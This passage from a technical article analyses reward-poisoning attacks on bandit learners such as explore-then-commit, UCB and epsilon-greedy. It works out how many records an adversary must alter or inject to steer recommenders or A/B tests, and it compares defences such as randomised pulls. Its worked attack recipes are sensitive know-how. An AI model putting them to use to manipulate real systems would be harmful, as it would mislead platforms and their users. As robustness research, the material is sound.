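Liu and Shroff derive this program for epsilon-greedy, but it also covers explore-then-commit, where the attack achieves more. Their constraint concerns only the next pull after the update. Epsilon-greedy may still make that pull at random, whereas explore-then-commit does not, and it pulls the same arm in every later round.

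In the five-arm example the program can be solved by hand if ξ is negligible. Spreading each arm's change evenly over its records keeps the sum of squares smallest, so only one number per arm remains to be found. The attacker raises the target and lowers the leading arms until they meet at a common level. If the arms with averages of 0.9 and 0.8 are the ones to lower, the sum of squares is smallest when the level is the mean of the three averages:

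(0.5 + 0.9 + 0.8)/3 = 0.733

The arms at 0.6 and 0.7 are already below this level, so the attacker leaves them unchanged. The table compares this solution with the earlier attacks, assuming each attack changes all of an arm's records equally.

| Attack | Total magnitude | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the target to 0.9 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Lower the other four arms to 0.5 | 100 | 5.5 |
| Make three arms meet at 0.733 | 46.7 | 2.9 |
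| Lower only the leader, to 0.8 (untargeted) | 10 | 1.0 |

Liu and Shroff tested their offline attacks in simulations with five arms and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The target arm's mean was 0, and the other means were random numbers between 0 and 1. In each of 1,000 trials, the learner ran for 1,000 rounds before the attacker edited the recorded rewards. Every attack succeeded. The effort ratio, which is the Euclidean norm of the changes divided by that of the original rewards, stayed below 10% for epsilon-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling (which draws a plausible mean for each arm at random and pulls the arm with the highest draw).

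The simulations did not include explore-then-commit, so these percentages should not be applied to it. The three simulated learners mostly pulled good arms, so the target's average was based on few records. Epsilon-greedy, for example, explored with probability 1/t in round t, or about seven or eight random pulls in 1,000 rounds. Explore-then-commit pulls the target as often as every other arm during exploration.

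As a rough calculation, suppose the other four means are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average values of four uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 when sorted. The common level is then (0 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3 = 0.467, and the effort ratio is about 53% for any m. By this measure, explore-then-commit would be harder to attack than the learners in the simulation. However, those learners continue to use genuine rewards after the attack, while explore-then-commit ignores them.

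### Yes/no rewards

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) also counts the number of altered records and the total magnitude of the changes separately. The two are equal in the many systems that record only whether something happened, such as a click or a purchase, because altering one of these records always changes it by exactly 1.

Suppose two arms succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, m = 200, and T = 10,000. The expected totals are 120 and 80. Changing 40 records produces a tie, so changing 41 of the 400 records reverses the expected result. The adversary can turn 41 of the worse arm's failures into successes, turn 41 of the better arm's successes into failures, or combine the two. The learner then loses an expected 0.2 successes in each of the remaining 9,600 rounds, or 1,920 in total, about 47 for each changed record.

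Here the adversary changes about 10% of the log. The share is the observed gap divided by the number of arms, so it is much smaller when successes are rare and the gap is therefore small. Suppose that in the test of two button positions with 10,000 users each, 3% of one group and 2.5% of the other buy something. These rates are invented but not unusual for a shop. The groups then make 300 and 250 purchases, so changing 51 of the 20,000 records, or about 0.26%, is enough to put the worse position ahead.

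Medical statisticians make a similar calculation, though usually without an adversary in mind. A trial's fragility index is the number of participants whose outcomes would have to be different for a statistically significant result to lose its significance. *Fragility measures for typical cases* describes the usual procedure, which changes non-events to events in the group with fewer events. The calculation is the same for a raising attack on yes/no data.

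Itaya, Isobe and colleagues (2022), in *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19*, examined 47 trials with 138,235 participants in total and found a median fragility index of 4. The reverse fragility index counts the changed events needed to make a nonsignificant result significant. *Application of the Reverse Fragility Index to Statistically Nonsignificant Randomized Clinical Trial Results* found a median of 8 across 167 trials.

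Removing significance takes fewer changes than reversing the order of the averages. In the example with 400 records, about 20 changes would remove significance at the usual 5% threshold, while a reversal would take 41. The medians of 4 and 8 therefore show that changing a few records can alter how people interpret a real trial, but not how many changes would reverse the order of its averages.

Ma and colleagues simulated an attack on a contextual bandit using real click logs. The logs covered three hours of the Yahoo! front page in May 2009, when the site was choosing among 20 news articles. The simulated attacker edited some of the first 8,000 records so that the learner would show a particular type of user the article it had ranked worst for that user. The attack worked for all three types of user they tried, with 82, 9 and 19 changed records. Every change turned a non-click on the target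 article into a click. Raising rewards suited this log well because nearly all of them were 0.

In the same experiment, changing 82 records, or 1% of the log, gave an effort ratio of 57%. The ratio was this high because, for yes/no rewards, it equals √(changed records / original successes), and the log contained only about 250 clicks. The ratio therefore does not measure the share of rewards changed, although Ma and colleagues interpret a median ratio of 0.26 in another simulation as meaning that the attacker had to manipulate about 26% of them.

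### Adding records instead of changing them

An outsider often cannot change genuine records. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that recommends restaurants. Nobody outside the company can overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers, but anyone can register fake accounts and review any restaurant, including ones the app has not recommended. Liu and Shroff's offline attacker, by contrast, can edit only the rewards of arms that the learner has pulled.

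When an adversary adds fake records, the attack that needs the fewest depends on the arms' averages. Suppose that explore-then-commit averages all the records filed under an arm, genuine and fake, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If an arm already has m records, the adversary must add m(b − a)/(1 − b) records with a reward of 1 to raise its average from a to b. To lower the average from b to a, it must add m(b − a)/a records with a reward of 0. Pushing an average close to 0 or 1 therefore takes many fake records.

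In the five-arm example, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 takes just over 400 fake records, because each reward of 1 is only slightly higher than the level the average has to reach. Lowering the other four arms to 0.5 takes just over 200. A mixture is much cheaper than either. With 60 fake successes the target's average rises to 0.6875, and 31, 17 and 2 fake failures bring the three leading arms just below that. The total is 110 records, which is the minimum. (A schedule with exactly 100 pulls per arm would make the extra records easy to notice if anyone counted them.)

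The order of the fake records doesn't affect an average, so the adversary can add them at any time before the commitment. Against UCB, timing can determine whether the attack succeeds. Zeng, He and colleagues simulated a learner choosing among ten films, with rewards based on real ratings, and made the least popular film the target. After a million rounds, their attacks had made UCB choose that film 99.68% of the time. When they added the same number of equally bad fake ratings at random times, UCB chose it only 0.02% of the time.

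### Acting before all the rewards are in

An adversary that must choose its alterations before seeing the rewards doesn't know how much alteration a reversal will require. In the running example, an adversary that knows the true gap and alters the rewards by the expected total of 52 units succeeds only about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to be above 0.5 as below it. To succeed with 95% probability, it needs about 76 units, a margin of 24 over the expected total. If it can watch and alter the first half of exploration but then loses access, only the second half remains uncertain, and the margin shrinks to about 17.

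An adversary that doesn't know the means has to estimate them too. For attacks on live rewards, Liu and Shroff allow for an error in each arm's average of

β(n) = √((2σ²/n) log(π²Kn²/(3δ)))

where n is the number of pulls so far, σ measures the noise and δ is the accepted probability of failure. With σ = 1, two arms, δ = 0.05 and n = 104, this is about 0.52 per arm. The allowance for both arms is then 1.04, or twice the gap that the attacker is trying to reverse. It's this large because it has to be valid in every round at once, for an attack that works without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. Explore-then-commit compares the averages only once, so an adversary that knows it faces this learner can manage with less.

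If the adversary can watch every reward until the end of exploration, it may not need a margin. In the yes/no example, the learner pulls the two arms in 200 pairs. The adversary can leave the log unaltered until the number of remaining pairs is only one or two more than the better arm's lead. From then on it records a failure for every pull of the better arm and a success for every pull of the worse one, which guarantees that the worse arm finishes ahead. On average this adversary waits for about 166 pairs, and it never changes more than one record beyond the minimum it would have needed if it had seen the complete log first. With unbounded rewards it could wait even longer and make the whole alteration in the last round.

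### Falsified data in two drug trials

There appears to be no well-documented public case of someone falsifying rewards during a bandit algorithm's exploration phase or a fixed-length website test. The closest documented case involves valsartan, a drug for high blood pressure that Novartis sells as Diovan.

Two Japanese trials, Jikei Heart and Kyoto Heart, reported that adding valsartan to patients' treatment reduced cardiovascular events. Journals retracted both reports in 2013. *Changes in Drug Utilization After Publication of Clinical Trials and Drug-Related Scandals* (Fukuma, Ikenoue and colleagues, 2021) attributes the retractions to fabricated data, but Retraction Watch's *Could bogus scientific results be considered false advertising?* (2017) notes that the Jikei Heart retraction did not cite data manipulation.

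A Novartis employee worked on both trials without disclosing his employer, according to a *New England Journal of Medicine* blog post. He told a government panel that he had not been involved in any manipulation. In 2017 a Tokyo court found that he had tampered with data, according to Jiho's *Court Finds Data Manipulation, but Not False Advertising* (2017). The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP describes the falsification as false information about patients who had never received the drug.

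The court still acquitted him and the company, because it did not consider publishing a scientific paper to be advertising. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in June 2021. In its press release about that decision, *上告審で無罪確定* (2021) ("Acquittal finalised on appeal"), Novartis apologised for not having acted appropriately in research led by doctors.

A trial of this kind resembles an exploration phase because researchers compare treatments on a limited group of patients, and doctors then treat many more people based on the result. Fukuma and colleagues studied monthly sales of valsartan and two related drugs in Japan and found that use of the three drugs was 12% higher after researchers began to present the trial results in October 2006. This is only an association, and falsified data cannot account for all of it. Companies promoted the drugs heavily, and one of the trials linked to the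 rise tested a different drug, where the scandal was about misleading promotion.

Doctors can also change their minds, unlike an explore-then-commit learner. Use of the three drugs fell by 19% after the scandals broke in 2013, more than six years after the first results.

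## What a known schedule gives the adversary

The schedule of explore-then-commit depends only on K, m and the rotation, so anyone who knows these can list every exploration pull in advance. The adversary then knows which arm the learner will pull in each exploration round, and that the data used to choose the final arm end at round mK. A learner can hide one of these without hiding the other. For example, if it shuffles the order of pulls but the length of exploration is known, the adversary still knows when exploration ends.

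### Knowing when exploration ends

An adversary that knows when exploration ends can wait until little uncertainty remains about how much it has to alter the rewards, and it alters nothing after round mK. If the learner instead draws m at random and keeps it secret, any round could be the last, so the adversary has to put the target arm ahead early and keep it ahead. With two arms, it still has to alter the rewards by about Δ per pair of pulls, or mΔ in total, whatever m is. The total is slightly higher than with a known schedule because the adversary has to offset the better arm's largest lead so far, which may exceed its final lead.

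A data-dependent stopping time also hides the end of exploration, but it depends on the rewards, which the adversary controls. In the running example (two arms, a gap of 0.5 and T = 10,000), a learner that knows the gap stops once one arm's total leads by 15.6. An adversary can give the wrong arm that lead by altering just the first pair of rewards, by a total of about 16 units. If it can change no reward by more than 1, it needs about 21 units, spread over the first ten or eleven pairs. Reversing the commitment after a public, fixed schedule of 104 pulls of each arm takes 52 units, so by this measure the learner with the data-dependent stopping time is easier to attack.

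### Knowing which arm comes next

If the exploration order is fixed, even a weak adversary, which acts before the pull, knows which arm comes next. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, 2021) points out that weak and strong adversaries are equivalent against any learner that chooses its arms without randomness. UCB is also such a learner, but the adversary has to know every reward recorded so far to predict UCB's next pull, while against explore-then-commit it only has to count rounds during exploration.

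Suppose the design agency that sells layout C cannot alter the news site's log but can pay visitors before they open the page. Each paid visitor agrees to leave at once if the page shows A and to scroll to the end if it shows C. If the site rotates the three layouts, the agency pays only the visitors who will see A or C. If the site picks a layout at random for each visitor, a third of the payments go to people who see B. The agency pays each visitor once, however many layouts its instructions cover, and the per-round maximum counts corruption in the same way.

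The difference grows with the number of arms. In an example with ten arms and m = 100, exploration lasts 1,000 rounds. The best arm has a mean of 0.6, the runner-up has a mean of 0.4, and the other eight have means below 0.4.

- With a fixed order, the adversary lowers the best arm's reward by 0.2 in each of the 100 rounds in which the learner pulls it. The expected cost of a tie is 20.
- With an independent random draw in each round, the adversary prepares two changes every time, lowering the best arm by 0.1 and raising the runner-up by 0.1. The two averages meet at 0.5. Each round costs 0.1, so the expected cost is 100.

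With K arms, the adversary must change the rewards by a total of mΔ if the order of pulls is fixed and mKΔ/2 if pulls are random, so randomising multiplies the required change by K/2. With two arms this factor is 1 and randomising doesn't help, because every pull is of an arm whose rewards the adversary wants to alter.

The gain also depends on whether the adversary pays for alterations that the learner never sees. With random pulls, the learner records a change in only about 200 of the 1,000 rounds, and these changes add up to the same 20 units as before. Random pulls therefore make the attack more expensive for an adversary who pays visitors in advance, but not for an intruder whose unused alterations cost nothing.

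### Guarantees for random pulls

Zhong and colleagues analyse this defence for best-arm identification. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 before and after corruption. The learner doesn't know the corruption budget C, which is measured by the per-round maximum. Their number of arms L and number of test pulls T correspond to K and N = mK in explore-then-commit.

Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking, or PSS(u), divides the N pulls into equal phases. In each round it pulls a surviving arm uniformly at random. After each phase it keeps roughly 1/u of the arms, judged only by rewards from that phase, so corruption in one phase does not carry over into the next average. With u = K there is a single phase, and the algorithm is a randomised version of Uniform Pull. With u = 2 it drops half the arms after each phase and is a randomised version of Successive Halving.

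For u = K, Zhong and colleagues prove that the chosen arm's gap is at most 8C/N, except with probability at most

4(K − 1) exp(−NΔ²/(192K))

where Δ is the gap between the two best arms. If 8C/N is smaller than Δ, the chosen arm must be the best one. The table gives the order of the error that each method tolerates, meaning how large a gap the chosen arm may have because of corruption.

| Method | Order of pulls | Tolerated error |
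|---|---|---|
| Uniform Pull | Fixed | CK/N |
| PSS(K) | Random | C/N |
| Successive Halving | Fixed | CK log₂(K)/N |
| PSS(2) | Random | C log₂(K)/N |

In the proof, the factor of K arises because the learner has only a 1/K chance of recording any change the adversary prepares for one arm's reward, so the recorded changes to that arm have an expected total of at most C/K over the whole test. The adversary can react to earlier draws but cannot predict the next one, and a concentration inequality shows that the recorded total exceeds 2C/K + log(1/δ) with probability at most δ. With C = 100, ten arms and δ = 0.05, this limit is 23. With a fixed order, the adversary could make all 100 units count against a single arm.

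The theorem's constants are too large for its bound to be useful in a test of ordinary length. In the ten-arm example, the bound on the failure probability is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. It falls to 5% only after about 316,000 pulls, or 31,600 per arm. The theorem is more useful for showing how protection grows with K than for estimating how much protection a given test has.

### Successive Halving has an earlier deadline

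Successive Halving pulls the surviving arms equally often on a fixed schedule and makes its first irreversible decision at the end of the first phase. An adversary therefore needs to corrupt only that phase. In Zhong and colleagues' attack, each reward is either a success or a failure, and every other arm trails the best by Δ. When the learner pulls the best arm, the adversary turns some of its successes into failures, so that its mean appears to drop by 2Δ. The best arm then looks worse than all the others, and the learner discards it.

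Successive Halving pulls each arm only N/(K log₂ K) times in its first phase, so an adversary with a budget slightly above 2ΔN/(K log₂ K) can make it fail with probability at least 1/2 in a long test. PSS(2) tolerates a budget of order ΔN/log₂ K, which is larger by a factor of order K.

Suppose all nine inferior arms in the ten-arm example have a mean of 0.4. Successive Halving has four phases of 250 pulls, and each arm gets 25 pulls in the first. To lower the best arm to a tie in that phase, the adversary has to change the rewards by a total of about 5 units, compared with 20 against explore-then-commit. Waiting until the end of the test to compare the arms is therefore an advantage against this kind of adversary.

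### A budget that defeats every algorithm

Zhong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can reliably identify the best arm once C/N exceeds 2Δ. They compare two situations:

1. Arm 1 is the best, but the adversary turns enough of its successes into failures that its mean appears to be Δ below arm 2's.
2. Arm 1's true mean really is Δ below arm 2's, and nobody alters anything.

The learner sees the same distribution of rewards in both situations, as long as the budget lasts. The right answer is arm 1 in the first and arm 2 in the second, so any algorithm is wrong with probability close to 1/2 or more in at least one of them. In the ten-arm example, this attack uses about 400 units of the budget.

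A smaller attack works by the same reasoning. If the adversary lowers the best arm by Δ/2 and raises the runner-up by Δ/2 in every round, the two arms look identical. The learner would see the same data if their true means were swapped and the adversary had made the opposite changes. This takes Δ/2 per round, or 100 units in the example, the same as reversing the choice under random pulls. Therefore, no way of choosing or analysing the 1,000 pulls could guarantee the right answer against a weak adversary with much more than 100 units.

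Another theorem covers an adversary that turns every success into a failure. The learner then sees only zeros and can do no better than guess, so it misses the best arm with probability approaching 1 − 1/K. The theorem assumes a budget of order KN, although N units always suffice under the per-round maximum because no reward can change by more than 1. The adversary needs no information about the learner and can plan the whole attack before the test starts.

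### What the simulations compare

Zhong and colleagues ran PSS(2), Successive Halving and Uniform Pull with 32 arms and 2,000 pulls, repeating each setting 100 times. Thirty arms shared a low mean, and the second-best arm's mean was a third of the way from the best arm's mean down to that low mean. The budgets in the table below follow from their formula, and the last three columns give the percentage of trials in which each method found the best arm.

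| Best mean | Low mean | Budget C | PSS(2) | Successive Halving | Uniform Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 76 | 42 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 91 | 64 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 74 | 51 | 19 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 72 | 45 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 83 | 64 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

These budgets are very small, and in the first row the adversary can turn only two successes into failures. Against PSS(2), the adversary starts its attack when each arm has only a 1 in 32 chance of being pulled next, so the learner has only about a 6% chance of recording either change. PSS(2)'s 76% accuracy is therefore close to its accuracy without an attack. Successive Halving pulls each arm about 12 times in its first phase, so losing two of the best arm's roughly five expected successes lowers its accuracy substantially.

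The Uniform Pull column is harder to explain. That method pulls each arm 62 times, which gives the best arm about 25 successes on average and the runner-up about 21. Removing two successes should leave the best arm on top in roughly 60% of trials, not 12%. Rerunning the published code would be a sensible check before relying on this column. The simulations also leave out PSS(K), so they do not compare explore-then-commit's exploration phase with its randomised version.

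Further simulations used 1,000 repetitions and larger budgets. With 32 arms and a budget of Δ/8 per pull, PSS(2)'s success rate approached 100% as the test grew longer, while Successive Halving's success rate stayed below 20% and seemed to approach zero.

### Attacking without watching the learner

Random choices make an attack more expensive without necessarily preventing it. The attack that Xu and colleagues designed never observes which arm the learner pulls. It has three stages:

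1. For C₁ rounds, set every arm's reward to 0.
2. For C₂ rounds, set the target arm's reward to 1 and every other arm's to 0.
3. Leave all later rewards alone.

In the first stage, all the arms look equally bad, so the learner keeps returning to the best arm and collects many zeros from it. The second stage puts the target arm ahead, and the learner then pulls the other arms too rarely for their averages to recover.

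In a simulation with two arms, means of 0.9 and 0.8 and 50,000 rounds, corrupting the first 100 rounds made UCB and Thompson sampling almost never pull the better arm again. Epsilon-greedy took 300 corrupted rounds, after which it pulled the better arm only when exploring. Because the attack alters both arms' rewards in each round, it works whichever arm Thompson sampling or epsilon-greedy randomly picks. To set C₁ and C₂, the adversary must know the target's mean reward or estimate it from the genuine rewards during the attack. *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (2025) extends the approach to two algorithms that learn to rank items from users' clicks.

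Xu and colleagues count every corrupted round, whether or not the learner pulls an altered arm in it. They prove that corruption can cause regret proportional to the horizon even when the share of corrupted rounds shrinks toward zero as the horizon grows. The result covers "mean-based" learners, which choose using only each arm's average reward and number of pulls, and become less likely to pull a trailing arm the more often they have tried it. Explore-then-commit doesn't meet the last condition, since it keeps pulling its chosen arm even if that arm falls behind.

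Explore-then-commit is also vulnerable, as a direct calculation shows. The attack needs no first stage, because the schedule already guarantees m pulls of the best arm. For the two arms in the simulation, the formula for a known gap gives m = 1,932. Setting the target arm's reward to 1 and the other arm's to 0 for 176 pairs of pulls, or 352 rounds, is enough to reverse the expected result.

Random pulls don't change this conclusion, because the budget an attack needs still depends on the length of exploration. If T is 10,000 in the ten-arm example, committing to the runner-up loses 0.2 in each of the remaining 9,000 rounds, for a total of 1,800. That is 90 units of regret per unit of attack budget with a fixed order and 18 with random pulls.

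### Where a random order fails

Randomising does not protect against a strong adversary, such as the one that Jun and colleagues study, because the adversary acts after the arm is drawn. Nor does it protect against an intruder who edits a stored log, since each record names its arm. Liu and Shroff write that the difference between acting before and after the pull "leads to opposite results": robust algorithms exist for an adversary that acts before the pull, while their own attacker, which acts after it, can steer any bandit algorithm. The draws also have to stay secret, because if the site generates a random order in advance and stores it where the adversary can read it, that order is as predictable as a fixed one.

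Independent draws also make the reward estimates less precise. Over 1,000 rounds with ten arms, an arm gets 100 pulls on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. PSS(K) divides an arm's total reward by the expected 100 pulls, not the actual number, so chance variation in the number of pulls adds noise to the estimate. For an arm that succeeds 60% of the time, the standard deviation of the estimate rises from 0.049 with exactly 100 pulls to 0.075. Getting back to 0.049 would take more than twice as many pulls.

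A shuffled list with exactly m entries per arm avoids this variation, but it becomes more predictable as it runs out. An adversary that sees past pulls can work out which arms remain, and it knows the last one for certain. With a single list of 1,000 entries, this helps only near the end. Shuffling in short blocks is much riskier. Suppose the learner pulls each of the ten arms once in a fresh random order, repeats this 100 times, and receives yes/no rewards. The adversary then knows which arm comes last in every block, and in about 20 of the 100 blocks it is the best arm or the runner-up. The adversary can reverse the expected result with fewer than 30 units by concentrating on the last few pulls of each block, compared with 100 for independent draws and 20 for a fixed order.

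### A fixed allocation protects arms from starvation

Some adversaries try to influence how often the learner pulls an arm. A uniform schedule fixed in advance protects against them, because they cannot stop the learner from pulling the best arm m times.

*MESHA* (Li and Zhong, 2026) studies a hiring platform that has a limited number of interviews to find the best of K candidates. Each candidate submits a profile in the form of a feature vector (a list of numbers) and may falsify it to improve their chance of being hired. Interview scores depend on the true profile plus noise. The candidates know the platform's algorithm, including its sampling rule.

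Standard algorithms for this problem use the reported profiles to decide whom to interview. One rule, G-optimal design, divides the interviews to minimize the largest uncertainty about any candidate's predicted score. Li and Zhong prove that this rule can give a candidate no interviews if that candidate's reported profile is a weighted sum of the others' profiles, with non-negative weights that add up to at most 1. The rule then treats that candidate as predictable from the rest.

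In the paper's example, the best candidate's true score is 0.5 and two rivals both have 0.45. The rivals report the profiles (0, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0, 0.9), and the best candidate reports (0, 1/2, 1/6), which is 5/9 of the first plus 5/27 of the second. The platform interviews only the rivals, predicts a score of 0.33 for the best candidate (the paper prints 0.4, which does not follow from its numbers), and rejects that candidate without an interview. Comparing the rivals' profiles with their interview scores does not reveal the attack, because the two agree. The example is somewhat contrived, since the attack works only if the best candidate also submits a false profile.

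MESHA interviews all surviving candidates equally often in each phase. It drops anyone whose profile predicts clearly better scores than the interviews produced, then keeps the better half of the rest. Li and Zhong simulated eight candidates with three-number profiles and averaged the results across 5,000 trials. MESHA's failure rate fell from 18.8% with 60 interviews to 5.6% with 800. The algorithm based on G-optimal design had a failure rate that approached 100% as the number of interviews grew, with or without the check on profiles, although it almost never failed when given the true profiles.

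The candidates in this model can falsify their profiles but not their interview scores, and Li and Zhong leave manipulated rewards to future work. Their guarantee also assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no candidate can gain by changing only their own strategy. The result therefore supports explore-then-commit's equal allocation but does not show that a predictable order is safe when someone can alter the rewards.

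### Equal shares in a random order

A learner can pull every arm equally often and randomise only the order. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2018) studies this combination for rewards that an adversary chooses arbitrarily but fixes before the test begins. The best arm is then the one with the highest total reward over all N rounds, including those in which the learner pulled another arm. A revised version from 2026 adds computer-checkable proofs of the main results.

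A fixed rotation can fail completely in this setting. Suppose one of ten arms gives a reward of 0 in the rounds when the rotation reaches it and 1 in all the others, while the other nine always give 0.5. Over 1,000 rounds, the first arm's total is 900 and each of the others' is 500, but the learner sees only zeros from the best arm. A learner that picks arms at random would see an average of about 0.9 from that arm.

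Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that a learner that pulls arms uniformly at random picks the wrong arm with probability at most K exp(−3NΔ²/(28K)), where Δ is now the difference between the two highest totals, divided by N. For ten arms and a gap of 0.2, this bound falls to 5% at about 12,400 pulls. They also show that, with at least 4,096 arms and a long enough test, no learner can improve on uniform random pulling in the worst case by more than a constant factor in the exponent. They suspect that the minimum number of arms is only a limitation of the proof.

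Their learner looks for the arm with the highest total after any corruption, which may differ from the arm that was best before it. With a limited budget, they are usually the same arm. Under the per-round maximum, an adversary can lower the best arm's total and raise another's by at most C each. In the ten-arm example, the expected totals over all 1,000 rounds are 600 and 400, so with a budget of less than about 100 units, the originally best arm should still have the highest total.

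When the rewards are not adversarial, uniform pulling spends many rounds on clearly inferior arms. A learner that concentrates on the leading arms may need up to about K/2 times fewer pulls, depending on the gaps and ignoring logarithmic factors. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that no learner can achieve the best rates for both kinds of rewards in general. They propose a compromise that pulls the arm currently ranked k-th with probability proportional to 1/k. With ten arms, the leader gets 34% of the pulls and the last-ranked arm gets 3.4%, so an adversary that makes the best arm look bad can at most cut that arm's share to about a third of the 10% it would get under uniform pulling.

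## Comparison with learners that keep exploring

Poisoning a learner that never stops exploring can take a smaller total change to the rewards than poisoning explore-then-commit, even though genuine rewards keep arriving and can correct a false average. In the running example (two arms, Gaussian noise of variance 1, a gap of 0.5 and T = 10,000), an adversary needs to alter rewards by a total of about 52 units to make explore-then-commit choose the wrong arm, but only about 9.6 to keep one well-studied version of UCB on the wrong arm for all 10,000 rounds. UCB and epsilon-greedy seldom pull an arm that looks bad, so once the best arm looks bad, the adversary has few rewards left to alter.

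### Epsilon-greedy

Jun and colleagues designed attacks on both learners for a strong adversary that doesn't know the arms' means. Their epsilon-greedy learner pulls every arm once, then explores with probability ε_t in round t. The attacker never touches the target arm's rewards. Whenever the learner pulls another arm, the attacker lowers that reward by the smallest amount that maintains this condition:

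(recorded average of the pulled arm) ≤ (average of the target arm) − 2β(n)

Here n is the number of times the learner has pulled the target, and β(n) is the error allowance that Liu and Shroff later adopted for their attack. The target's average may be up to β(n) too high now and up to β(n) too low later. A margin of 2β(n) therefore keeps the target ahead whatever its later rewards are, except with a small probability δ.

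The learner then pulls the target whenever it isn't exploring, so the attacker has to act only when exploration picks another arm. If ε_t = cK/t, the learner explores each arm about c(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) times, which is roughly c log T. Each time it explores a non-target arm, the attacker has to lower the reward by about as much as that arm's mean exceeds the target's, so the total reduction also grows in proportion to log T.

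For example, suppose the learner in the running example picks arms at random for 20 rounds and then explores with probability 20/t in round t. Over 10,000 rounds it makes about 72 exploratory pulls of the better arm, so the attacker has to change rewards by a total of about 72 × 0.5 = 36 units, plus an allowance for noise. If the exploration probability ε stayed at 0.1 throughout, the learner would make about 500 such pulls, and the attacker would have to change rewards by a total of about 250 units and continue to the last round.

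In both cases the learner explores the inferior arm as often as the better one, so the total amount by which the attacker changes rewards is about the same as the reward the learner loses through exploration. The same is true of explore-then-commit with two arms. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* links the two quantities more generally. Its attacker replaces every reward from a non-target arm with 0. The number of rewards it has to replace depends on the regret the learner would have had without an attack, and is small if the learner wastes few pulls.

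Jun and colleagues simulated the attack on a learner that explored with probability 1/t in round t. There were two arms, with a gap of 0.1 between their mean rewards and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The learner pulled the inferior arm in 6 of 10,000 rounds without the attack and in 9,994 with it. In longer runs with various gaps, the total change the attacker made to the rewards grew in proportion to log t, and faster when the gap was larger.

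### UCB and the first reward

The version of UCB that Jun and colleagues attacked pulls each arm once and then computes its optimistic estimate, or index, as

average + 3σ√(log t / N)

where N is the number of pulls of that arm so far and σ measures the noise. The attacker uses the same condition as before but adds an extra margin d, so that the other arm's average is at least 2β(n) + d below the target's. UCB returns to that arm only when its bonus exceeds d. By round T, this has happened at most about 9σ² log(T)/d² times.

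With d close to σ, the total alteration again grows in proportion to log T. A larger d makes each alteration bigger, but fewer are needed. An attacker that knows the horizon does best with d of order σ√log T, which lowers the total to order Kσ√log T. In simulations of 10 million rounds with two arms, UCB pulled the inferior arm in all but two rounds under attack, but in only 156 rounds without the attack. Most of the total alteration occurred near the start.

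Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, points out that an attacker that knows T can finish during the first K rounds. In the running example, an arm with a single pull has a bonus of 3√log(10,000) = 9.1 at the end of the horizon. The attacker lowers the better arm's first reward until it is 9.1 below the target's mean. This takes 9.6 units on average, because the reward starts 0.5 above that mean. UCB then doesn't try the better arm again until about round 12,000. (The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the target's mean. Zuo's version adds a margin because the target's first reward is itself noisy.)

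Without an attack, this UCB learner would pull the inferior arm about 236 times and have a regret of about 118. The attack raises its regret to about 5,000, which is roughly 510 extra units of regret per unit of alteration, compared with 94 for explore-then-commit. Attacking a UCB learner with the smaller bonus √(2 log t / N) would take even less alteration, about 4.8 units.

Zuo's main attack can be run without knowing the horizon. After the n-th pull of a non-target arm, it pushes that arm's average below the target's by 2β plus 3σ × 1.1ⁿ. Because this margin grows exponentially with n, UCB pulls each non-target arm at most 12 times by round 10,000, and the total change to the rewards is still of order √log T, ignoring much smaller factors.

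Zuo also proves that no attack on UCB can improve on this order. For two arms, keeping UCB away from the better arm in all but a small fraction of rounds requires total reward changes of at least order Δ + σ√log T. In the running example, the constants in the proof give a minimum of about 2 units, so an attack might need less than 9.6 units but not vastly less. Against epsilon-greedy with exploration of order 1/t, the minimum is of order Δ log T, which Jun and colleagues' attack achieves. Zuo concludes that UCB is "perhaps the most easily exploitable algorithm" when compared with randomised ones.

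### Forced pulls dilute an alteration

The attack on UCB requires little corruption because, after one pull, the altered reward is the only one recorded for the arm, so lowering it by 9.6 lowers the arm's average by 9.6. After the 104 forced pulls of explore-then-commit, lowering one reward by 9.6 lowers the average by only 0.09.

Continued exploration actually makes the attack more expensive. Suppose UCB also had to pull each arm 104 times before using its index. The attacker would then have to offset both the gap and the bonus that remains at the end of the horizon, which takes about

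104 × 0.5 + 3√(104 × log 10,000) = 52 + 93 = 145 units

or slightly less, since the target has a small bonus too. With only about 20 forced pulls of each arm, attacking UCB would cost about as much as attacking explore-then-commit with 104. UCB is therefore the easier victim here because it starts with so little data, and a few more initial pulls would remove the difference.

### An attack that doesn't need to know the learner

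Both of these attacks exploit the way a particular learner chooses arms. Liu and Shroff designed an online attack that needs to know neither the learner nor the means. They call it ACE, for "adaptive attack by constant estimation". The attacker keeps its own averages of the genuine rewards. Each time the learner pulls a non-target arm, it lowers the reward by

(genuine average of that arm) − (genuine average of the target) + β for each of the two arms

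or by nothing if this is negative. With high probability the reduction exceeds the true difference between the means, so every other arm appears worse than the target. A learner whose regret normally grows only as log T then treats the target as the best arm and pulls the others about log T times. The reductions have a fixed upper limit, so the attacker's cost also grows as log T.

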